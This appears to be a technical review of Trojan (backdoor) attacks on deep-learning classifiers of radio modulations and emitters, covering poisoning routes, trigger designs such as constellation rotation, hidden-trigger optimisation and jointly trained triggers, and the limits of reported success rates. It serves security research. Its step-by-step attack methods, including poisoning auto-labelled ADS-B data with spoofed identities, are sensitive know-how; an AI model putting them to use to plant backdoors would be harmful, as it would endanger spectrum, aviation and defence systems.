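# Trojan triggers in deep-learning classifiers of radio signals and emitters

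## Radio signal classifiers, emitter identification and Trojans

A radio signal classifier assigns a short recording of a radio signal to one class from a fixed list. The classes may be modulation schemes (the ways a transmitter can encode data on a radio wave) or individual transmitters. Engineers want such classifiers for finding interference, sharing spectrum and defence. Since about 2016, research has moved from hand-designed rules to deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled recordings.

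A Trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden rule that such a network learns in training. The network behaves normally until a signal contains a particular feature, the trigger, and then it outputs a label chosen by the attacker. Adding a trigger to a recorded signal is easy, but a trigger sent by radio must pass through a transmitter, the air and a receiver that the attacker may know nothing about, all of which change the waveform. Most published experiments add the trigger to recorded signals, so they do not show whether it would still work after transmission.

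### Signals as points in a plane

A receiver measures a radio wave many thousands or millions of times a second. Each measurement yields two numbers, the in-phase part I and the quadrature part Q, which describe how strongly the wave matches a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency. *Radio-FM* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation, which combines the pair into one complex number, r[n] = I[n] + jQ[n], where j is the square root of −1 and n counts the samples. Each I/Q sample can be plotted as a point, with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical. The point's distance from the centre is the wave's amplitude, and its angle is the phase.

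Digital modulation sends data by moving the wave among a small set of agreed points, called the constellation. 8PSK (phase-shift keying) has eight points spaced 45 degrees apart on a circle, each standing for three bits. 16-QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation) has sixteen points in a four-by-four grid, each standing for four bits. The 8PSK points are all the same distance from the centre, while the 16-QAM points lie at three different distances, and a classifier can use this difference to tell the two schemes apart.

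A phase shift by an angle θ multiplies every sample by e^(jθ), which moves the point (I, Q) to

(I cos θ − Q sin θ, I sin θ + Q cos θ).

A phase shift of 30 degrees, for example, moves (1, 0) to about (0.87, 0.50). It rotates the whole constellation without changing any point's distance from the centre. Received constellations are routinely rotated because the receiver's oscillator does not start in phase with the transmitter's. O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017), in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, therefore gave each simulated signal a random phase between 0 and 360 degrees.

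### From 128 samples to a label

*Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) describes an early network that assigns a label to a segment of signal. The segment has 128 samples, enough for 8 to 16 transmitted symbols, and enters the network as a grid of two rows, I above and Q below. The first layer slides 256 filters, each three samples wide, along the rows. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 would give a large output wherever the signal rises steeply, and the researchers found edge and gradient detectors of this kind when they plotted the filters of a smaller version of the network. The second layer has 80 filters that span both rows, so it can respond to I and Q changing together, as they do when the phase changes.

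A layer of 256 units then combines the filter outputs from the whole segment, and the last layer produces eleven scores, one for each modulation. The softmax function turns each score z_i into e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j), so the results are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the largest value.

In training, an algorithm compares these outputs with the correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The loss does not specify which features of the signal the network should use. Trojans depend on this, because the network may come to rely on any feature that predicts the label in the training data, even one that has nothing to do with modulation.

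### Which modulation, and which transmitter

Sankhe, Belgiovine and colleagues (2018), in *ORACLE*, trained a rather similar network, also on 128-sample segments, to tell individual radios apart. They point out that a modulation classifier cannot do this because it recognises only the scheme a transmitter uses. It puts two radios that both send 8PSK in the same class, whereas specific emitter identification puts them in separate classes. Specific emitter identification is the military term for recognising individual transmitters; civilian papers mostly use the term RF fingerprinting.

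The RF fingerprint is the set of small distortions that a transmitter's own hardware leaves on everything it sends. I/Q imbalance arises when the circuits for I and Q differ slightly in gain, or when the angle between them is not exactly 90 degrees. Sankhe and colleagues model it as

s_d(t) = μ s(t) + ν s*(t),

where s is the intended signal and s* its mirror image across the I axis. Perfect hardware has μ = 1 and ν = 0. A pure gain error stretches the 16-QAM grid in one direction and squeezes it in the other, and an angle error skews it. The power amplifier adds nonlinearity: close to its maximum output it typically amplifies less than it should, which pulls the outer points of the grid inwards. An oscillator that runs slightly off frequency makes the constellation spin. At a million samples a second, an offset of 1 kHz turns it by 0.36 degrees per sample, or about 46 degrees over a 128-sample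 segment. Phase noise makes the angle jitter, and a DC offset moves every point the same way.

A classifier trained on recordings may learn more than the transmitter's fingerprint. In two experiments with the same devices at different locations, Sankhe and colleagues measured accuracies of 98.60% and 87.13%. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reports a network that reached 99.95% accuracy in training on four transmitters. On recordings made later at another location, the network labelled one of the four as a particular other device 98.71% of the time. The experimenters conclude that it had mixed hardware features with features of the surroundings and the transmitted data. The receiver also adds its own I/Q imbalance and oscillator error, so the fingerprint in a recording reflects both the transmitter and the receiver.

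### Pre-trained radio models

Until recently, research groups usually trained one network for one task, with a label for every example. Work from 2025 and 2026 increasingly starts from a pre-trained model, a network that has learned general features from large unlabelled collections and that others then adapt. *RIS-MAE* (2025) applies this idea to modulation classification by training a network to reconstruct hidden parts of an I/Q sequence, then fine-tuning it with a small number of labels.

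Radio-FM does this on a larger scale, with 15 collections of modulation, radar and communication signals. Zhou and colleagues first divide each recording by its root-mean-square amplitude. They then cut the I and Q streams into short patches, hide a large share of them (for example, 75%) and train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to fill the gaps. For a new task, they replace the reconstruction part with a small classifier and either keep the pre-trained weights fixed or train the whole network further. In the abstract they claim the best result on 13 of 15 test collections, including some for emitter identification, but in the introduction they give 12. The amplitude step removes any trigger that only makes the whole signal louder, but it leaves a phase shift unchanged.

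Pre-training mainly reduces the number of labels needed. In *IQFM*, Mashaal and Abou-Zeid (2025) adapted one pre-trained encoder to RF fingerprinting with 500 labelled examples per class and reached 96.05% accuracy, slightly below the 96.64% of a network trained with labels from the start. With one example per class, the pre-trained encoder reached 66.9%, about 2.5 times the accuracy of the network without pre-training.

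### A definition of a Trojan

Let f be a trained classifier, x a signal with the correct label y, T a function that adds the trigger, and t the target label, the class that the attacker wants to see. The classifier carries a Trojan if, for nearly all signals,

f(x) = y, and f(T(x)) = t when y ≠ t.

The first condition keeps the Trojan hidden because f performs well when tested on ordinary signals. T can be as simple as a phase shift, T(x) = e^(jθ)x, which Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) used in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, the first such experiment on signal classifiers. T can also be more elaborate. In *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) compute a trigger waveform and place it where the classifier is most vulnerable.

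The formula doesn't specify where T acts. Let s be the waveform the attacker means to send and C be everything that hardware, channel and receiver do to it. An inserted trigger is written into the samples after reception, so the classifier receives T(C(s)). A transmitted trigger is added to the waveform before transmission, so the classifier receives C(T(s)). These signals can be quite different, so success with an inserted trigger does not establish success with a transmitted one.

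### Measuring a Trojan

Three quantities recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test signals that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test signals from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. The poisoning ratio is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

Suppose an attacker wants 16-QAM signals to pass as 8PSK. The training set has 1,000 signals, half of each kind, and the attacker adds the trigger to 50 of the 16-QAM signals and changes their labels to 8PSK. The finished model then gives these invented results on 200 test signals:

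| True modulation | Test signals | Model outputs 8PSK, no trigger | Model outputs 8PSK, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8PSK | 100 | 92 | 95 |
| 16-QAM | 100 | 12 | 85 |

Without the trigger, the model correctly classifies 92 of the 8PSK signals and 88 of the 16-QAM signals, so clean accuracy is 180/200, or 90%. The attack success rate is 85/100, or 85%. This rate excludes the 8PSK signals because they already belong to the target class, and including them would raise it to 90% even though the attack would be no more effective. Some of the 85 successes may be ordinary mistakes, since the model classified 12 of the 16-QAM signals as 8PSK without the trigger.

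The poisoning ratio here is 50/1,000, or 5%, but an author who counts only the 16-QAM examples would report 10%. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu use different denominators, describing 100 poisoned samples as 10% in one place and 48 as 6% in another, which implies totals of 1,000 and 800. Clean accuracy needs to be compared with that of the same network trained on unaltered data, since 90% would be a warning sign if the network trained on unaltered data reached 97%.

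### Other attacks on the same classifiers

An adversarial example is a signal with a small change that an attacker has computed to fool a trained model. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) describes a simple two-phase signal that a network mistakes for OFDM, the many-carrier scheme used in Wi-Fi. The attacker needs no access to training and exploits weaknesses that the model already has. In a Trojan attack, the attacker instead picks the trigger first, and training then makes the model respond to it.

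Ordinary poisoning corrupts the training data to make the classifier worse in general, so a drop in clean accuracy can expose it. A Trojan usually enters through poisoned data too, but it damages only the classification of signals that carry the trigger. A jammer transmits noise or interference so that the receiver cannot make out the signal, which affects a plain radio as much as a neural network.

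Imitation attacks are easier to confuse with Trojans. The attacker tries to pass as an authorised transmitter by replaying its signals or copying their format. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* reports that such an attacker passed as some legitimate device in 95.96% of attempts, with no influence over training. The recordings behind that figure come from the attacker's own receiver, and it is unclear whether they went through the attacker's transmitter before the test. The paper calls the weakness a "backdoor", although nobody planted it. It came from poor generalisation, and the attacker could not freely choose a trigger.

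### The datasets that recur

*Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) introduced a family of public synthetic datasets as a common benchmark. One of them, RadioML 2016.10a, has eight digital and three analogue modulations in segments of 128 samples. Its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), signal power divided by noise power in decibels, runs from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2, with 1,000 segments per modulation at each level, for a total of 220,000. No classifier does well at −20 dB, where the noise is a hundred times stronger than the signal. The survey *Research Progress of Deep Learning Enabled Automatic Modulation Classification Technology* lists many networks with an average accuracy of 61% to 64% over the whole range, while several exceed 85% at 0 dB. Some errors are unavoidable even in clean signals because, as O'Shea and colleagues noted in 2016, a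 short 8PSK segment may happen to use only constellation points that QPSK, the four-phase scheme, also has.

The 2018 set, RadioML 2018.01a, has 24 modulations, segments of 1,024 samples and SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. Zhou and colleagues count 2,555,904 segments, which is 4,096 per modulation and SNR level. The accompanying 2017 experiments also used over-the-air recordings, for which O'Shea and colleagues placed two software radios almost side by side in a laboratory. Even over this short distance, networks trained on simulated signals, with accuracies of 84% to 96%, scored only 64% to 80% on the recordings until the team retrained their last layers. DeepSig, the company that distributes the RadioML sets, now offers them for historical and educational use and advises researchers to collect real data for new work.

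The usual dataset for emitter identification is the one Sankhe and colleagues recorded for ORACLE. Sixteen USRP X310 software radios sent Wi-Fi frames with the same address fields at 2.45 GHz, and the team collected over 20 million samples from each. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) still uses these recordings for training, specifically those made at 14, 26, 38 and 50 feet. A single fixed USRP B210 received all the signals, so the dataset cannot be used to test how a fingerprint or a trigger would appear at a different receiver.

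## How a Trojan gets into a signal classifier

To use a Trojan, an attacker needs access both while the network is being trained and when it is classifying signals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. It treats control of the training samples, their labels, the model's weights and the source code as separate capabilities. With radio signals, an attacker can gain access during use through a transmitter within range or malicious software inside the receiver.

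### Editing a dataset and its labels

In Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's experiment, the attacker can change the training data but never sees the model. The attacker rotates some signals from other classes, gives them the target label and replaces the originals with them, so the network can reduce its loss by associating the rotation with that label. In a test with only 16-QAM and 8PSK, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at every SNR with 100 altered signals. With 400, accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of a network trained on unaltered data.

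Davaslioglu and Sagduyu suggest that an attacker could insert a Trojan at several points, including during data collection and the manufacture of the chip that runs the classifier. They also warn about public datasets, which many groups train on. Salmi and Bogucka (2026) argue in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* that editing a finished dataset is often impractical. The attacker must get past security monitoring, the owner may restore a clean copy after noticing suspicious access, and the stored data may be normalised rather than raw. These objections are strong when an organisation keeps the dataset on its own protected systems, but weaker when it downloads the dataset from somebody else.

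The wrong labels give the victim the best chance of noticing the attack. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a person who inspects the examples is likely to find them. That works for photographs, but hardly anyone can recognise a modulation scheme from 128 pairs of numbers. Radio engineers can, however, use older mathematical tests. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2023) notes that the fourth-order statistics used in conventional modulation recognition do not change when the constellation rotates. At least when noise is low, a conventional classifier would therefore still recognise the rotated signal as 16-QAM and reveal that the label 8PSK is wrong. Labels are harder to check in emitter identification, because no comparable formula identifies a transmitter.

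### Altered signals with correct labels

Clean-label poisoning uses only correct labels, which makes the Trojan harder to teach. If the attacker adds a trigger to correctly labelled 8PSK signals, the network can still recognise them by their constellation, so it does not need the trigger to classify them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that this is why attacks designed for wrong labels fail when the labels are right. A very strong trigger can overcome this problem, but in one such attack on images, the network came to depend on the trigger and no longer recognised target-class images without it. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks on images generally need a higher poisoning ratio and still succeed less often.

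Huang and colleagues get round the problem by keeping the trigger out of the training data. In their example, the attacker wants the network to classify 8PSK signals as BPSK, the two-phase scheme. The attacker generates a random pattern 40 samples long and places it at a random position in an otherwise empty segment of 128 samples. Adding this segment, t, to an 8PSK signal gives a triggered signal, y* = y_8PSK + t, which the attacker uses only as a model to copy. The attacker then takes a genuine BPSK signal and looks for a small change p that solves

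minimise ‖f(y_BPSK + p) − f(y*)‖², subject to |p_i| ≤ δ for every i.

Here f(y) is the list of internal features that the network computes from a signal y. The expression to minimise is the squared distance between the features of the altered BPSK signal and those of the triggered 8PSK signal. The constraint keeps the change small by limiting every element of p to δ, which Huang and colleagues set at 0.0001. The altered signal keeps its correct label, still looks like BPSK when plotted, and would be classified as BPSK by a conventional test, but the features that the network computes from it resemble those of an 8PSK signal with the trigger.

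The attacker finds p by projected gradient descent. Each step adjusts p slightly to bring the two sets of features closer together, then cuts any element that exceeds δ back to the limit. The algorithm stops when the distance is small enough or after 5,000 steps. When the victim later trains on the altered signals, the network learns to associate this region of its feature space with BPSK. Triggered 8PSK signals fall in the same region, so the network classifies them as BPSK too, although the trigger never appeared in the training data.

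Huang and colleagues used RadioML 2016.10a and VT-CNN2, a convolutional network of the kind that O'Shea and colleagues introduced in 2016. At each SNR, the training set had 250 ordinary 8PSK signals, 150 ordinary BPSK signals and 100 altered BPSK signals, so the altered signals made up 20% of the training set and 40% of the BPSK class. The team fine-tuned the network to separate the two classes and tested it on 200 triggered 8PSK signals. The attack success rate was almost 100% at all SNRs. The team plotted the error rate on clean signals instead of giving a single accuracy figure, and described the error as low above −5 dB.

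The success rate calls for some caution because some of the successes at very low SNR must be ordinary mistakes between the two classes. The pattern also covers 31% of the segment, and the paper doesn't give its power relative to the signal. Huang and colleagues adapted their method from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019), which attacked image classifiers under tighter conditions. That trigger covered less than 2% of the picture, and the attack added 100 altered images to 800 ordinary ones in the target class. In a two-class test, accuracy on triggered images fell to 40%, a success rate of about 60%.

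Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who transmits the pattern so that it combines with the 8PSK signal at the receiver. Their simulation adds the two together and assumes that the channel leaves the pattern unchanged, so the result applies to a trigger inserted directly into the signal rather than one transmitted over the air. The training signals also did not pass through a channel after they were altered. An attacker who could only transmit would need a change of at most 0.0001 per sample, computed for one particular recording, to survive noise and an unknown receiver.

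The attacker also needs access to a model to compute f and its gradients. Huang and colleagues assume that the victim fine-tunes a pre-trained VT-CNN2 whose features the attacker can use. The attacker no longer needs to change labels but must know the network, which is plausible if the victim starts from a public model. Huang and colleagues also applied the hidden attack to RF fingerprint authentication in a separate paper.

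This need for a model is common in clean-label attacks on images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds that they typically require substitute data, more elaborate optimisation or detailed knowledge of the victim's network. The need may be avoidable. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label attack whose trigger comes from a fixed formula, so the attacker doesn't have to train a model or analyse data. It reports better results than earlier attacks that make similarly small changes. Its experiments are on images, so it is unclear whether a similar formula would work for I/Q samples.

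### Outsourced training and published models

A developer who lacks computing power may pay a machine-learning service to train the network. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2023) consider what a malicious employee of such a service could do. The developer sends the service the network design and training data, so the employee can change the samples, labels and loss function, and optimise the trigger and the model together. The attack's average success rate was over 99.2% across two datasets, one for modulation and one for device identification, while accuracy on clean signals fell by less than 0.6%.

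The developer tests the finished model on private recordings before accepting it, but this gives little protection against a Trojan because the recordings do not contain the trigger. The developer could train a second model elsewhere and compare the two, but that would use the computing time that outsourcing was supposed to save.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the receiver, for example by tricking its user into installing malware that writes the trigger into received samples. This is a strong assumption, and an attacker who can rewrite samples inside a receiver may also be able to rewrite the classifier's output. The Trojan would then mainly help to hide the tampering. Because the 99.2% depends on control of the receiver, it is not evidence that a trigger sent by radio would work.

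An attacker who publishes a pre-trained model has much less control over the victim's system. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, describe an attacker who retrains a clean model on a small unlabelled dataset and uploads it as an improved version. The attacker never sees the victim's recordings or labels and takes no part in later training, so they cannot choose in advance which device a trigger will lead to. Instead, they prepare several triggers that should lead to different wrong devices. The victim can check who published the model, measure its accuracy on clean signals and retrain some layers on trusted data. The researchers tried to make their attack survive this retraining.

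### Transmitting signals for others to record

An attacker with no access to anyone's files or computers could still transmit signals where a collector is likely to record them for training. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes poisoning at the collection stage as an attack that needs no inside access, provided the altered data can pass human inspection. The attacker can choose the waveform and build a trigger into it, but the collector assigns the label. If the attacker sends a 16-QAM signal with a trigger, the collector will normally label it 16-QAM, so the network learns, if anything, to associate the trigger with 16-QAM.

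Neither of Salmi and Bogucka's papers solves this problem. In their paper on power amplifiers, the attacker distorts the signal before transmission, and the distorted signal passes through a simulated channel into the training set. However, the equations also change the label of each distorted sample to the target scheme, and the paper does not explain how someone at the transmitter could do this. In their paper on computed trigger waveforms, they again change the labels and give the attacker access to the training dataset. The trigger is physical in both cases, but the attacker still needs the kind of dataset access that the amplifier paper calls impractical.

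Whether an outsider can influence the labels depends on how the collector assigns them. When Sankhe and colleagues recorded the ORACLE dataset, they knew which of their sixteen radios was transmitting, so an outsider had no obvious way to get a signal labeled as one of those radios. Some security studies, including *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, rule out false training data from the start.

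Automatic labelling can give an outsider control of the label. Large collections for emitter identification often take their labels from the transmitted messages, because nobody could label millions of recordings by hand. Aircraft broadcast their identity in unencrypted ADS-B messages, and *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Real-World ACARS and ADS-B Radio Signal Classification* (2019) labels 13 million such signals with the identities of 5,157 aircraft. *Deep Complex Networks for Protocol-Agnostic Radio Frequency Device Fingerprinting in the Wild* (2019) uses the hardware addresses that devices send, which required turning off address randomisation. *Fisher Information Limits of Satellite RF Fingerprint Identifiability for Authentication* (2026) uses 3.84 million Iridium messages that decoding software had labelled by satellite. It excludes messages with a decoding confidence below 80%, but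 a false identity in a clear message would pass that test.

If the collector's software labels each signal with the identity in its message, an attacker could send a trigger along with the target's identity, and the software would add the wrong label. *Zero-Bias Deep Learning for Accurate Identification of Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (2020) calls ADS-B "extremely vulnerable to identity spoofing attacks", yet uses decoded ADS-B messages as its data. Some selection rules would hinder an attacker who invents a new identity. *Class-Incremental Learning for Wireless Device Identification in IoT* (2021), for instance, drops every aircraft with fewer than 500 samples and keeps only the 100 most frequently seen. An attacker who uses the identity of a common aircraft would avoid this obstacle, though the collector might notice the same identity arriving from two places at once.

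*Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels* (2024) tests part of this route. Its system retrains on signals collected where the devices are in use, to adapt to the real channel. The experiment had 20 legitimate devices and 5 rogue devices, and the rogue devices sent messages under a legitimate device's identity while the system collected samples. The researchers conclude that this stage needs a countermeasure. The experiment supports the claim that an outsider can contaminate a labelled training set by radio, but the false messages carried no trigger, so it does not show that an outsider can plant a Trojan that way.

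Modulation classifiers are less exposed to false identities because a collector can measure modulation from the waveform with a conventional test instead of trusting the message's contents. The attacker would then have to defeat that test as well as the network.

An insider could also change the label after the recording, but the attack would then need access to the dataset again. Clean-label poisoning needs no false label, because the altered signal belongs to the target class. The difficulty is designing a change that still affects the network's features after transmission, which Huang and colleagues did not attempt.

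### What the success rates have in common

| Route and example | Control during training | Knowledge of the model | How the trigger reaches the classifier | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited dataset: Davaslioglu and Sagduyu | Samples and labels | None | Phase shift of dataset signals | 16-QAM classified as 8PSK, two classes |
| Clean-label poisoning: Huang and colleagues | Samples | Features and gradients of the pre-trained network | Added to dataset signals | 8PSK classified as BPSK, two classes |
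| Outsourced training: Zhao, Tang and colleagues | Samples, labels and the whole training process | Complete | Malware in the receiver | Triggered signals assigned to one chosen class |
| Published model: Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Weights of the pre-trained model | Complete for that model, none for the victim's classifier | Added to I/Q samples | Different triggers lead to different wrong devices |
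| Transmitted trigger: Salmi and Bogucka | Waveform and labels | None, but access to the training dataset | Simulated transmission | Triggered signals assigned to one chosen class out of eleven |
| False identity: *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels* | Waveform and the identity used as label | None | No trigger | Not a Trojan test |

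The attacks' success rates are not directly comparable because they were measured under different conditions. Outsourced training succeeds over 99.2% of the time, but the attacker controls the entire training process and the receiver. Editing the dataset succeeds over 90% of the time without control of either. The hidden attack's near-100% rate comes from a two-class test in which one in five training signals was altered. Random guessing would produce a 50% success rate in that test, compared with about 9% in a test with eleven classes.

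Comparisons within a single paper can have the same weakness. Salmi and Bogucka compare their computed trigger with two earlier attacks, all at a poisoning ratio of about 4%. At 8 dB, their attack succeeds in 79.4% of cases and the better of the earlier two in 78.2%. But both earlier attacks assume an attacker who knows the model and inserts the trigger after reception, while Salmi and Bogucka's attacker does not know the model and adds the trigger before transmission. The similar success rates therefore do not mean that the attacks are equally difficult to carry out or equally likely to work by radio.

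## Triggers inserted into recorded signals

An attacker who can edit recorded samples may rotate them, add a pattern to some of them or hide a pattern in a transformed version of the signal. The classifier then receives exactly the trigger the attacker designed, which helps explain the high reported success rates.

### Rotating the constellation

The first attack of this kind, by Davaslioglu and Sagduyu in 2019, teaches a network to classify rotated 16-QAM signals from RadioML 2016.10a as 8PSK. The attacker turns all 128 samples of a segment by the same angle θ, multiplying each pair (I, Q) by the matrix

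G_θ = [cos θ, sin θ; −sin θ, cos θ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. This is a clockwise phase shift, equivalent to multiplying the complex sample by e^(−jθ). With θ = 30 degrees, the grid point (3, 1) moves to about (3.10, −0.63).

Checking the signal's power would not reveal the rotation. Some angles are useless as triggers. A 90-degree rotation, for example, maps the 16-QAM grid onto itself. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu write that a small angle is enough, but they plot results for different SNRs and numbers of altered signals, not for different angles.

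The tilt is the only consistent difference between the relabelled segments and the other 16-QAM segments, so the clean signals must have a usual orientation. If every segment had a random phase, the network could not learn to distinguish tilted signals from untilted ones.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu averaged their results over 50 runs of a network with seven convolutional layers, deeper than the 2016 network of O'Shea and colleagues. With as few as 100 altered signals, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and even 400 barely affected accuracy on clean signals.

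Their figure of 10% for 100 altered signals seems to be a share of only the 16-QAM segments at one SNR. They used 80% of the data for training, which would leave 800 segments of each class, or 1,600 in total. If so, the poisoning ratio over the whole training set was 6.25% with 100 altered signals and 25% with 400. With 400, half of the original 16-QAM training segments carried the trigger and the wrong label, yet the network still recognised unrotated 16-QAM about as well as before.

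Changing the labels also makes the classes unequal in size, which may inflate the attack success rate in heavy noise. With 400 altered signals, 1,200 of the 1,600 training segments would be labeled 8PSK. At −20 dB, a network that can barely distinguish the signals does best by classifying every signal as 8PSK. Its attack success rate would be 100% and its clean accuracy 50%, which a network trained on unaltered data would also reach by guessing. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report clean accuracy only for both classes combined, so their figures don't rule this out.

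The explanation doesn't hold at higher SNRs. At 10 dB, the reported clean accuracy is about 80%. Even if every error were a 16-QAM signal mistaken for 8PSK, that would be only 40% of the unrotated 16-QAM signals, compared with 90% of the rotated ones, so the rotation must account for the difference.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu describe a transmitted trigger. The attacker sends the rotated signal G_θ x, and the receiver picks up

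y = H G_θ x + n,

where H is the effect of the channel and n is noise. The attacker does not need to know H. In the experiment, however, they rotated segments of a finished dataset that already contained noise, so they tested an inserted trigger. Salmi and Bogucka nonetheless cite the 2019 paper as having shown that a fading channel does not affect triggers. The experiment doesn't support that claim, since it never sent a rotated signal through a channel that adds an unknown rotation of its own.

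### Training the trigger and the network together

Zhao, Tang and colleagues object to rotation because a tilted constellation differs from that of a normal signal, so a filter for unusual signals could detect and remove it. They instead add small values to about a tenth of the samples in a segment. Tang, Zhao and colleagues extended this work in a 2024 journal paper, *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*.

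The trigger, δ, is a list with one I value and one Q value for each altered sample. The values start as random draws from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance as the clean data. The attacker computes this variance separately for I and Q:

σ² = (1/NS) Σ_j Σ_m (x_{j,m} − x̄_j)².

N is the number of segments, S is the number of samples in each, x_{j,m} is sample m of segment j, and x̄_j is the mean of segment j. The starting trigger is therefore random noise about as strong as the signal in the samples where it appears.

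Zhao, Tang and colleagues tried three placements in time:

- a continuous run at the start of the segment;
- samples at regular intervals;
- samples at random positions.

They expected the continuous run to be the easiest to notice, because several unusual values could occur in a row. In their pseudocode, the attacker fixes the positions before training, so even the randomly placed trigger occupies the same positions in every segment.

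In the rotation attack, training changes only the network's weights. Here it changes the trigger as well. Let f be the network, L the usual classification loss, t the target label and x_k + δ a segment with the trigger added at the chosen positions. The method uses three sums:

L_C = Σ L(f(x_j), y_j), over the clean segments,

L_P = Σ L(f(x_k + δ), t), over the poisoned segments,

L_M = Σ MSE(Z(x_k + δ), Z(x_k)), over the poisoned segments.

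L_C is large when the network misclassifies clean signals, and L_P is large when triggered signals do not receive the target label. L_M, the squared-error penalty, is the mean squared difference between each segment with and without the trigger. The function Z first standardizes the data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

The attacker then looks for the weights that minimise

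L_C + αL_P + βL_M

and the trigger that minimises

αL_P + βL_M.

The constants α and β set the balance among a successful attack, a small trigger and good performance on clean signals. The penalty L_M appears in both expressions but directly affects only the trigger, because it does not depend on the weights.

The rescaling by Z matters because the modulation data run from about −3 to 3, while the transmitter data run from −0.08 to 0.08. Without rescaling, the same proportional change would produce a squared error about 1,400 times larger in the modulation data, and no single β would suit both datasets. Some tuning is still necessary, and Tang and colleagues set α and β to 0.3 and 0.2 for modulations but to 0.2 and 0.05 for transmitters.

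Training makes 100 passes through the data. In each pass, the algorithm adds the current trigger to the poisoned segments, computes L_P and L_M, and adjusts the trigger slightly to reduce their weighted sum. It then computes L_C on the clean segments and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum of all three terms.

Because the algorithm adjusts both the trigger and the network's weights, it can move the trigger towards features that the network already associates with the target label while making the network more sensitive to the trigger. A weaker trigger should then be enough. Adjusting only the trigger would produce an adversarial example, and adjusting only the weights would produce an ordinary Trojan with a random pattern.

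### Success rates and test conditions

Zhao, Tang and colleagues tested the attack on a residual network (a deep network with shortcut connections between layers) that classifies modulations, and on the ORACLE network, which classifies transmitters. They poisoned 10% of the training data and altered 10% of the samples in each poisoned segment. They repeated the training with each class as the target and averaged the results. The ranges below cover the three placements.

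| | Modulation classification | Transmitter identification |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 24 | 16 |
| Segments | 98,304 segments of 1,024 samples | 2,500,800 segments of 128 samples |
| Signal conditions | 30 dB SNR | One receiver, 2 feet from the transmitters |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 99.28% to 99.61% |
| Clean accuracy with the Trojan | 92.12% to 92.54% | 97.66% to 98.56% |
| Clean accuracy without the Trojan | 92.50% | 98.19% |

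The trigger's placement made almost no difference to the attack's success. Tang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks make poor use of the order of samples in time. An attacker who controls the samples can therefore choose the least noticeable placement with almost no loss of success.

The attack also worked with fewer altered examples. Zhao, Tang and colleagues found that success was high and stable once the poisoning ratio reached 4%. Tang and colleagues tested lower ratios and found 1.4% was enough for both tasks. The trigger needed to cover only about 6% of a segment (60 of 1,024 samples, or 8 of 128). The starting variance had little effect.

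Huang and colleagues used a longer pattern in their hidden attack, 40 of 128 samples. When they varied its length between 20 and 60 samples, longer patterns succeeded more often. Their pattern was random and training never adjusted it, which may be why it had to be longer. The comparison is rough because their attacker could not change the labels or control the victim's training.

The signal conditions were very favourable. At an SNR of 30 dB, the noise has a thousandth of the signal's power. Judging by the number of segments, the modulation data come from a single SNR level of RadioML 2018.01a. A classifier in use would also receive much weaker signals, and the 100% success rate wasn't measured on those. In the transmitter experiment, the training and test signals were recorded with the same receiver at the same distance.

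Malware in the receiver also adds the trigger with the exact values that training produced and at the exact positions the network was trained to respond to. A trigger that has to pass through an amplifier, a channel and an unfamiliar receiver would not keep those values or positions exactly.

The journal version does not add a live radio test. Tang and colleagues use the same two datasets, the same split between training and test data, and the same compromised receiver. They mention that an attacker could compromise a transmitter to inject the trigger, and they say that all three placements would work in a real-time attack because the attacker can fully control the I/Q samples that enter the network. That is true of malware in the receiver but not of someone transmitting from a distance.

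### Measuring how visible a trigger is

Zhao, Tang and colleagues measure visibility with the normalised mean squared error (NMSE). For a clean segment x and the same segment x′ with the trigger,

NMSE = Σ (x_i − x′_i)² / Σ (x_i − x̄)².

The NMSE is the energy of the change divided by the energy of the clean signal after subtracting its mean. The mean of a radio signal is usually close to zero, so the NMSE is roughly the trigger's power divided by the signal's power, which in decibels is the trigger-to-signal ratio.

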